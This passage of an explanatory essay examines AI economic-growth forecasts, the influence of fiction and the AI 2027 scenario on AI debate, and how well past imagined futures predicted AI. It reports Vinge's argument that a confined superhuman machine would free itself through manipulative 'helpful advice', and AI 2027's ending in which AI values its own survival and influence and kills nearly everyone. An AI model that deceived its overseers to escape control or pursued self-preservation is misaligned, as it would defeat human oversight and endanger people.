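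In the slow version, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. It makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines will eventually do everything or people will always keep some tasks. In the fast version, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations must fail before then, but the preceding decades would already be unlike any in economic history.

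Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's work to argue for patience. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fastest scenario is too slow. By July, that scenario had growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

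The historical estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines took over in each period, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

Jones and Tonetti's model is closer to Sytsma's than the results suggest, because it also treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within any single task. The bottlenecks arise because the tasks depend on one another and machines take them over one at a time. Once machines could do the last remaining task, the economy in the model would roughly become Agent World. Sytsma assumes that such machines could start work almost immediately.

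Weak links may offer less protection against harm than against disruption. Jones points out that breaking a single link can do a lot of damage, so someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such damage would not have to wait until AI can do nearly everything, as the benefits might.

### Productivity so far

In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) found that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent. The evidence so far rules out very little of that range. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, but he cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth (Fortune,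 2026).

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed 6,000 company executives, in a study that Princeton (2026) summarises. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but the executives reported that it had hardly affected employment or productivity in the past three years. They expected it to double productivity growth over the next three.

A doubling would be far more than Acemoglu predicts and far less than explosive growth. If the whole economy is starting to behave like the computer industry, the change should soon be visible in the national accounts, because growth of 6 percent in 2030 would be hard to miss.

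## How fiction and scenarios enter forecasts

A growth model can predict infinite income before 2060 without describing any of the events that would lead to it. It leaves out who owns the machines, whether anyone steals them, and how the army responds. People who want to think about such events usually tell stories, and they were telling stories about AI before the technology existed.

### From Vinge to the AI companies

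Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected recursive self-improvement to follow, with each step taking less time than the last, and he called this the Singularity because people's existing models of the world would stop working. He also wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

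Vinge thought science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the problem, because they try to write specific stories about what technology will do. They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) avoids this problem by inventing a physics that allows superhuman minds only in the outer parts of the galaxy, and one of those minds threatens everyone else.

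People still use several arguments from Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up, and asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. He expected laws against such machines to fail, because a country that obeyed them would lose out to one that didn't. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* says that nearly all the concepts in today's AI arguments appear in this essay and an earlier one from 1983.

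Vinge influenced the AI companies partly through Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 1998 post to a mailing list, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky described his earlier hopes of building his own planet and exploring the galaxy. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library, and "my world was altered". He later co-founded the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring the Singularity forward. He inspired a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and helped connect DeepMind with the investor Peter Thiel.

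The same fears influenced the companies that followed. Farrell recounts in Programmable Mutter that OpenAI's founders said they chose a non-profit structure because commercial pressure might lead developers to risk human extinction. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it was becoming greedy and careless.

Farrell and Shalizi call it a scandal that a dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate. They enjoy the novels but object to non-fiction that treats the same material as a forecast, since novelists tend to take more care over complications and few of them claim to be prophets. They also find the stories too tame, because a machine that turns the world into paperclips seems to them less strange than what markets and bureaucracies have already done to human life.

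The history is right but incomplete. Vinge credited the idea of machines designing better machines to the statistician I. J. Good, who had presented it in the 1960s as an argument, not a story. An idea can also come from a novel and still be true. The history is more useful for explaining why people in AI companies think of this future first, and why fewer writers have described slower, messier ones.

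### How the authors built *AI 2027*

The best-documented AI scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. In its main ending, an AI company automates its own research, and its systems develop goals of their own and kill nearly everyone in 2030. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described the project as rigorously researched science fiction.

Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team worked through one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it all and started again. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games about the development of AGI.

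"AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 calculations to train and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the fictional Agent-1 gets 4 × 10^27, 200 times as many as GPT-4. From 2027, AI systems in the story start to speed up AI research, and the scenario projects faster progress than the earlier trends would give. "AI 2027" warns that this part is much harder to predict.

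The date rests on a separate calculation. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company, faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. They started from METR's measurements, which showed that in March 2025 the best model could complete tasks that take a person 15 minutes, with 80 percent reliability. They estimated that this task length was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought an AI would need to manage tasks that take a person about a month and a half, while Lifland put the required length at ten years.

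The table shows the results, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI's help to researchers along the way.

| Task length needed | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| 10 years | 16 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

In the last column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so an AI could handle a task of any length by the end of 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of 80 about the length needed, but on this assumption that shifts the date by only eight months. Lifland gave this sort of acceleration a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic gave it 40 percent.

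The data on acceleration were thin. The doubling time for task length was 7 months over the whole period since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, but the recent figure came from few models. In an interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland gave a more conceptual reason to expect acceleration. Someone who can finish a 100-year project needs few extra skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many. He admitted that he had trouble making this argument rigorous, and that his belief in eventual acceleration didn't depend much on the data. In a note added in December 2025, the team wrote that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

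Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a second method, in which they took a test of AI research skills, predicted when AI would master it, and added time for each remaining gap between the test and the real job. A critic in the online discussion *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people are bad at listing such gaps and find new ones whenever AI closes the old ones. A respondent replied that earlier tests had been more obviously remote from the real job, but conceded that people once thought of chess much as they now think of the current test.

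After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's middle estimate was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters whom the team had asked for an independent view gave 2033. The story nevertheless has it happen in 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, which can come before the middle estimate when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also had a middle estimate of about 2027 when they began, though it had moved later by the time they published. Lifland told Filan that moving the events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so they mostly left them alone. The team later found a programming error that had made one model's date about nine months too early, and its replacement model of December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later.

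Some parts of the story, such as what the AI would want, had no trend to extrapolate from. The team wrote down several hypotheses about its goals and picked one, in which the AI comes to value knowledge, influence and its survival for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

AI 2027 calls its leading company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The authors added a second, more hopeful ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too certain.

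They also had to decide how eventful to make the scenario. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include such an event, although the chance of at least one in two years is 52 percent. A plausible story therefore needs some unlikely events, and Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few. Critics can then correctly object that any particular one was very unlikely.

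### What writing a story can reveal

A scenario can include events that a graph of test scores leaves out, such as theft. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model speeds up the company's research on algorithms by 50 percent, so China could gain almost as much by stealing it. Chinese spies then have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one, because they will probably get only one chance. Even if the theft never happens, this reasoning gives an AI company a good reason to improve its security before it automates its research, because a model that can do that research will be worth stealing.

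The tabletop exercises add players' decisions to the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, 8 to 14 players spend four hours on the game, which starts at the scenario's April 2027. The project chose that month because it is the last that feels to its team "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most games end with superintelligence. In some of them China invades Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. These results show how differently events can unfold from the same starting point, but the share of games that end in war isn't a probability of war, because the organisers wrote the starting position and the players know that it's a game.

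A failed attempt to write a scenario can also expose an assumption. The team tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took more than two or three months, but couldn't produce one that seemed realistic because it needed too much cooperation between governments. In the published version, the company slows down briefly and gets lucky.

This is better evidence of the authors' assumptions than of how the world works. The same team did later write a scenario with a long slowdown. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, the United States and China agree on a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that the scenario is a proposal rather than a prediction. That makes it easier to write, since the governments only have to be able to cooperate,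 even if they are unlikely to.

Scenario writers can explore several futures instead of following a single story. The Centre for Future Generations borrows from morphological analysis, in which planners list the main uncertainties and the ways each could turn out, then look at the combinations. This makes it harder for one future to dominate, though readers are less likely to remember any of them.

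### Why vivid futures seem likely

The day before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He gave them detailed scripts that included the states each man carried. Those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, reported in the same 1978 paper, people imagined either a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team. Of those who pictured a good season, 63 percent expected the team to earn a place in a major end-of-season game, compared with 40 percent of those who pictured a bad one, though neither group had learned anything new about the team. The groups were small, so the exact gap means little.

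Experts have this problem too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982 and published the results the next year. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14 percent. They asked the other group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations was, and the average answer was 0.47 percent.

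An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason, since every future with both is also a future with a suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The first group may also not have thought of Poland, in which case the story corrected an estimate that was too low. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which was further from the truth.

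The arithmetic for longer stories is unforgiving. Suppose a scenario has five steps:

1. AI automates programming on schedule.
2. A rival steals the model.
3. Automated research leads quickly to superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence has the wrong goals.
5. The company carries on anyway.

If each step has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 percent. Every step is likely, yet the story will probably not happen. (The 80 percent is only for illustration, and nobody on the team proposed it.)

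This is a good reason not to believe a story just because each part seems plausible, but a much weaker reason to dismiss its ending, which might come about in other ways. If there is a 25 percent chance of reaching the same ending when the story goes wrong somewhere, the ending's total probability rises to about 50 percent. Lifland, for example, thinks the bioweapon in *AI 2027* is one mechanism among many, and that people would lose control anyway once misaligned systems ran everything.

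Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump roughly even odds at each and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself refute the forecast. But if a candidate survives the first three stages, that is evidence about his chances in the fourth, and giving him even odds at every stage ignores it.

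In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who later identified the superforecasters, describes asking specialists on Canada and Japan to work through branching scenarios about those countries, including one in which Quebec left Canada. Afterwards the specialists raised the probabilities of several incompatible futures at once, so that the totals came to well over 100 percent. Flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were the worst affected because they could see how almost any story might come true.

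Overestimates are easy to correct when an expert has judged several rival futures. If the expert gives three of them probabilities of 60, 50 and 40 percent, the total of 150 percent shows that the estimates are too high, and they have to be scaled down to about 40, 33 and 27 percent. Someone who has read only *AI 2027* doesn't get this warning, because the probability they give a single scenario can't exceed 100 percent.

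### Fiction is not evidence, for or against

Yudkowsky's own career began with a Vinge story, but his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* objects to people who cite *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in a discussion of AI as though they were historical cases. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good film. Even a viewer who rejects the film's version may start from it and adjust, for example by asking whether the robots will really have red eyes, and so neglect possibilities that are nothing like it.

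Kokotajlo agrees, and told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its authors aren't trying to represent reality correctly, whereas his team had worked hard at accuracy. That distinction is fair for the calculations about computing power and task length. It applies less to the whistleblower and the treaty, which are there to move the story forward. If readers find the treaty convincing, that shows the team writes well, not that such a treaty is likely.

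The opposite mistake is to dismiss an idea because it sounds like science fiction. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made real atomic bombs possible. Wells had most of the details wrong. His bombs went on exploding for days, and airmen dropped them by hand. The novel was a poor guide to the weapon, but people who dismissed the idea as fiction would not have prepared for it at all. Whether a bomb was possible depended on how neutrons behaved, which physicists could measure.

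Likewise, Vinge's novels about superhuman minds are no reason to believe in such minds or to doubt them. His argument depends on whether machines can do the research that improves machines, and on how quickly the returns on that research diminish.

Fiction may also affect AI systems directly, because language models' training text includes stories about rebellious robots. *AI 2027* suggests that this is why familiar science fiction plots recur in the behaviour of real models. If so, a story can help cause what it describes, though that wouldn't make it a good forecast when it was written.

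### Whether to write scenarios at all

The *AI 2027* team asks its critics to write their own scenarios and offers $2,500 for a good one. They argue that claims about the future are often too vague to check, and that a concrete story lets people see later who was right. They also pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2035 or 2045.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to write a detailed scenario. In AI as Normal Technology, they say that this kind of forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview, in which the effects of AI follow from what the technology can do and a careful author can work them out. If the effects depend on what millions of people and institutions decide, a detailed story about 2045 is mostly invention. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have usefully thought about how to prepare for an industrial world but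 could never have predicted computers. They would rather measure the present, and they want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a field.

They have a good reason for refusing to give dates, but it doesn't excuse them from imagining the future at all. They already do so in part of their original essay, which describes a world with far more advanced AI in which people remain in control. Critics may reasonably ask how the world gets there and what would show that it was going wrong. An author has to write down the intermediate steps to discover that one of them doesn't work, as the *AI 2027* team did with its hopeful ending.

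In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) defends a more limited sort of speculation. He argues that waiting for harm can mean acting too late, especially with software that can reach billions of people in a single update. He gives the example of programs that discriminate against minorities. The damage has so far been smaller than the early research might have led people to fear, which makes the warnings look exaggerated, but he thinks this is partly because the researchers raised the alarm in time.

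Lazar's rule is to stay within the "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from current AI and current institutions. Within that range, he makes conditional claims rather than predicting how everything will turn out. AI agents might stall because they are unreliable, learn to do whatever a competent person can do on a computer, or go well beyond that. Lazar asks what each outcome would do to an economy in which a few large companies own the main online platforms. He concludes that capable agents would tend to concentrate power further, though a law or a better design could counteract that tendency.

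He is less sure about forecasting AI that transforms every part of society. He says that predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress would be like predicting what someone will do with infinite wishes from a genie. But he suspects that we can forecast transformative AI if it resembles today's systems and arrives in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. In his view, anyone who rejects either condition should stop speculating about it. The first condition has held up well so far, since the leading AI agents of late 2026 still run on language models. The second gets harder to meet the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, especially if AI itself is changing the world in the meantime.

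Much of *AI 2027* could survive under Lazar's rule if it were rewritten as conditional claims. For example, if a model speeds up research by half, a thief who copies it gains most of that advantage, whether this happens in 2027 or 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that claim without accepting the rest of the scenario. The new version would have to omit the dates and the 2030 bioweapon, and it would probably lose most of its readers.

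## How well imagined futures have predicted AI

*AI 2027* would be much harder to check without its dates. People have checked two of Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios claim by claim, along with the predictions of three famous science fiction writers.

### How to score a story

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so someone who gave 80 percent to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better. Stories seldom include probabilities, so graders need another method for them.

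People who check an imagined future against events start by splitting the story into separate claims. In "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay from August 2021, Kokotajlo used one sentence to describe the size, cost and training time of the biggest AI models of 2023, and how many of the world's chips they used up. He could have been right about the cost and wrong about the size. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) found 35 claims in the parts of the essay about 2022 to 2024, and gave each 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong.

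Graders also need to decide what would make a claim true, preferably before they look at the evidence. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. Spicer listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive successes. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models. Whether Kokotajlo was right depends on how much bigger a model has to be to count as "substantially" bigger.

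Some claims are also much easier to get right than others. "The hype is building", a claim about 2022, was fairly safe. Spicer therefore rated difficulty from 1, for something generally known already, to 5, for a claim that no trend supported, and multiplied the rating by the points for correctness. A near miss on the hardest kind of claim earns 5 points, while a clear success on something experts already expected earns 4. That seems a reasonable reward for boldness, but Spicer rated the difficulty in 2025, when it was hard to remember how strange an idea had sounded in 2021.

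A harder problem is that people remember the stories that came true. Suppose 1,000 people each write a story containing ten claims, and each claim has a 50 percent chance of being right. By luck alone, about 11 of the stories will get at least nine claims right, and people will later share those stories. This effect may explain some of the 2021 essay's current fame. *AI 2027* is a cleaner test because it became famous within weeks of publication, before anyone could know how accurate it would be.

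### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Spicer's grades for the essay were as follows.

| Year | Claims | Clearly right | Clearly wrong | Ambiguous or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| All three years | 35 | 19 | 7 | 9 |

Fifty-four percent of Kokotajlo's claims were clearly right. For a rough comparison, the annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions for the following year, and 33 of 69, or 48 percent, came true in full. Kokotajlo did slightly better while predicting up to three years ahead, though the two sets of claims may not be equally hard. Spicer also spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*.

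Spicer skimmed the results and had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. Nobody seems to have counted the two groups separately, but Kokotajlo's conversation with Collier in 2026 supports that impression. Before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo had written that developers would care less about making models bigger and would instead let them run for longer, write "notes to self" before answering, and work in "bureaucracies" where one model checks another. Models now reason at length before they answer, and AI agents delegate work to one another. He also predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

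His biggest social prediction was that AI would produce a flood of effective propaganda and censorship. He thought that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using entirely separate technology, and a coalition led by Mormons would have built its own internet. None of that happened. Elon Musk bought Twitter and some people left for Bluesky, but AI had little to do with either.

Kokotajlo attributes the difference between his technical and political predictions to how he made them. He made the technical ones by asking what someone could do next with a program that predicts text, and then what they could do after that. For the political ones, he extended a trend from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be moderating discussion in favour of the left. He expected them to use AI to do this more effectively and conservatives to leave in response. Instead, that kind of moderation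 went out of fashion, and some of the companies supported Donald Trump. A political trend can reverse because people tire of it, so it is harder to predict than an engineer's next step, which is often visible in the technology itself.

But Kokotajlo's correct and incorrect predictions don't divide neatly into technical and social ones. He expected developers to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used programming, mathematics and web research instead. He also predicted that new chip factories would start to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. Some of his economic predictions held up well, including that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recover their training costs within about a year, and that AI would not yet have raised economic growth in 2026.

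Social claims are also harder to grade than claims about things like chip factories. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but that its real effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he had feared, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presented the new scenario in 2025, cited the old one as evidence that Kokotajlo could forecast well. It said he had got everything right, but it also listed exceptions. For example, he had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022.

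### *AI 2027* against events

The AI Futures Project grades the *AI 2027* scenario by how quickly its predictions come true. If an event predicted for 12 months after publication takes 16 months, progress is running at 75 percent of the predicted pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall figure at about 65 percent.

The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. In the scenario, AI reached 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of 2025. The best actual model reached 74.5 percent, barely above the scenario's starting point of 72 percent. The scenario also had the leading company earning at a rate of 18 billion dollars a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about 20 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at 500 billion dollars in October, four months later than in the scenario.

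Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent, but the authors averaged by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate. This made their own forecast look worse, which is some reason to trust the choice.

They then used the pace to revise their dates. In the scenario, AI starts advancing from automating all programming to superintelligence in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the advance would start at the end of 2027. This calculation is easy to check, but it assumes that events are following the scenario's path and differ only in speed.

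*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's grading from August, raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 percent. The authors thought their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next chapter was less accurate. In it, China combines its AI companies into one national effort, and there was no sign of that. They had also expected OpenBrain, the story's leading company, to be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff, but judged that the real companies weren't yet secure against their own AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspected it was a poor measure.

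*AI 2027* shows a pattern similar to the 2021 essay's, with more accurate predictions about programming and revenue than about governments and the public. The forecasters did most of this grading themselves. The independently run *AI 2027 Tracker* lists evidence for and against each claim, but it uses the project's own grades as one reference point. Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of task AI can handle in real work, but he still calls forecasters of this kind "stunningly accurate" in many cases.

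### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The authors pushed their expected dates back during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the full automation of programming moved from 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April.

The largest change in the forecasts came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

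Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4 percent. *AI 2027* may therefore prove closer to what happens than the more careful model that the same people built after it.

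That conclusion depends heavily on one estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. AI's contribution to research had been one of the scenario's worst results in both earlier gradings. Within three months it went from far behind schedule to ahead of schedule, largely because someone new had estimated it. This makes it a weak basis for judging whether the scenario is on track.

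These dates are also easy to misread. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* complains that the Guardian, the Washington Post and other newspapers presented a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. The forecasts also now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a government or company does, and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters could fairly say that their condition wasn't met, but the forecast would remain untested.

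### Asimov as a forecaster

*AI 2027* can be checked against less than two years of events. Karnofsky wanted a much longer record to help him decide how seriously to take predictions about AI decades ahead. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. He explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he chose them because they had thought hard about future technology and because he couldn't be accused of picking them only for being famously right.

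Arb scored Asimov's predictions on the scale from 0 to 2 that Spicer later borrowed. They averaged 0.82, a little worse than a near miss, and looked an average of 36 years ahead. Spicer gives Kokotajlo an average of 1.43, although the counts in the table above give 1.34. With difficulty included, Asimov scored 2.50 out of 10 and Kokotajlo 3.37. Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking more than ten times as far ahead, and 0.82 seems rather good for that distance. But no one scored what a sensible, unimaginative engineer of Asimov's time would have predicted, so it is hard to say how much his imagination added.

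The scores also depend on who awards them. The project took about eight weeks of one person's work and used workers hired online. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer later had a language model repeat the exercise on an article Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article, and the model found 15. Ten predictions were on both lists, and seven of those received the same score. The model missed a prediction that people would return to the Moon "in force", and careful readers could easily disagree about how many astronauts "in force" means.

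The article is also a newspaper piece, not a novel, and people don't judge Asimov's novels as forecasts. Arb's work is therefore better evidence of whether people who invent futures for a living forecast well than of whether their stories come true.

### Forecasts without a story

Most forecasters answer specific questions with a number or a probability rather than writing stories. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

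| What they were forecasting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026 | 100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
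| Task length AI can handle with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecast was even less accurate. The researchers' estimate of 2054 is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

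The general mistake was in choosing which trend to extend. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone with no expertise and no imagined scenario would have done better by extending the faster trend, but they would have needed a reason to choose it.

*AI 2027* chose it and went further, so it naturally compares well with these forecasts. Todd calls it one of the most accurate, though the 70 to 90 percent score he cites comes from its authors' own grading. Even *AI 2027* underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It forecast a rate of 38 billion dollars a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around 65 billion.

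A survey about 2025 allows a closer comparison, because respondents were answering similar questions in the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results, and the AI Futures Project compared some of them with its own. Respondents expected 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the real figure was 81. The scenario's forecast for the same test was also too high. Respondents underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by about half, whereas the scenario's figure for the leading company was only slightly too low.

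The cautious forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. In 2021 Kokotajlo had also predicted no large effect on growth, so this result doesn't show that surveys predict better than stories. The ranking still depends on the subject, because the boldest forecasters look best when graded only on test scores and revenue but would look much less impressive on propaganda, public concern and national policy.

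### What a good record is evidence for

The best argument for writing stories is that they raise questions nobody has asked. While drafting his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo realised that once millions of people were talking to chatbots, they would ask whether the chatbots had feelings, and the companies would have to choose the replies. He predicted that the companies would start with flat denials and that some would later move to more interesting answers, which is roughly what happened. Someone would have had to think of the question before a superforecaster could put a good probability on that outcome.

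It is much less clear that writing a story makes a forecast more accurate. Kokotajlo also followed AI closely, reasoned carefully about the technology and used other people's work on trends, so he might have done equally well with a list of numbers. Comparing one unusually good scenario writer with a panel of superforecasters can't show whether writing the scenario helped. To test that fairly, researchers could recruit many people with similar knowledge, ask half of them to write a scenario first, and then give everyone the same forecasting questions.

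The successes are also less independent than they look. When AI improves quickly, test scores, task lengths and revenue all tend to rise together, so a forecaster who correctly expected fast progress will get many claims right from that one judgment. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same forecaster would have got them all wrong, and Todd might have praised the superforecasters' judgment instead.

Collier told Kokotajlo that the accuracy of his first scenario made her more nervous about his second. Asked how much that accuracy should count, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The 2021 essay followed AI from text predictors to chatbots, then to reasoning models and agents. *AI 2027* depends on several further changes, including the automation of research, and Kokotajlo accepts that this probably makes it harder to get right. The claims graded so far are about companies,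 tests, money and governments, and none is about what a superintelligent machine would want, which the scenario's worst ending depends on.

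## Where people who disagree part ways

A forecast of AI's impact combines several smaller forecasts, each of which depends on the ones before it. The first is about capability, or what AI can do in a test, and the second is about autonomy, or how much of that it can do with nobody checking. The later ones cover adoption, the effect on the economy, and who gains power. People who agree about capability can still disagree about every later step, and modest disagreements at each step can compound into a large one about AI's overall impact.

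### The same capability, two forecasts

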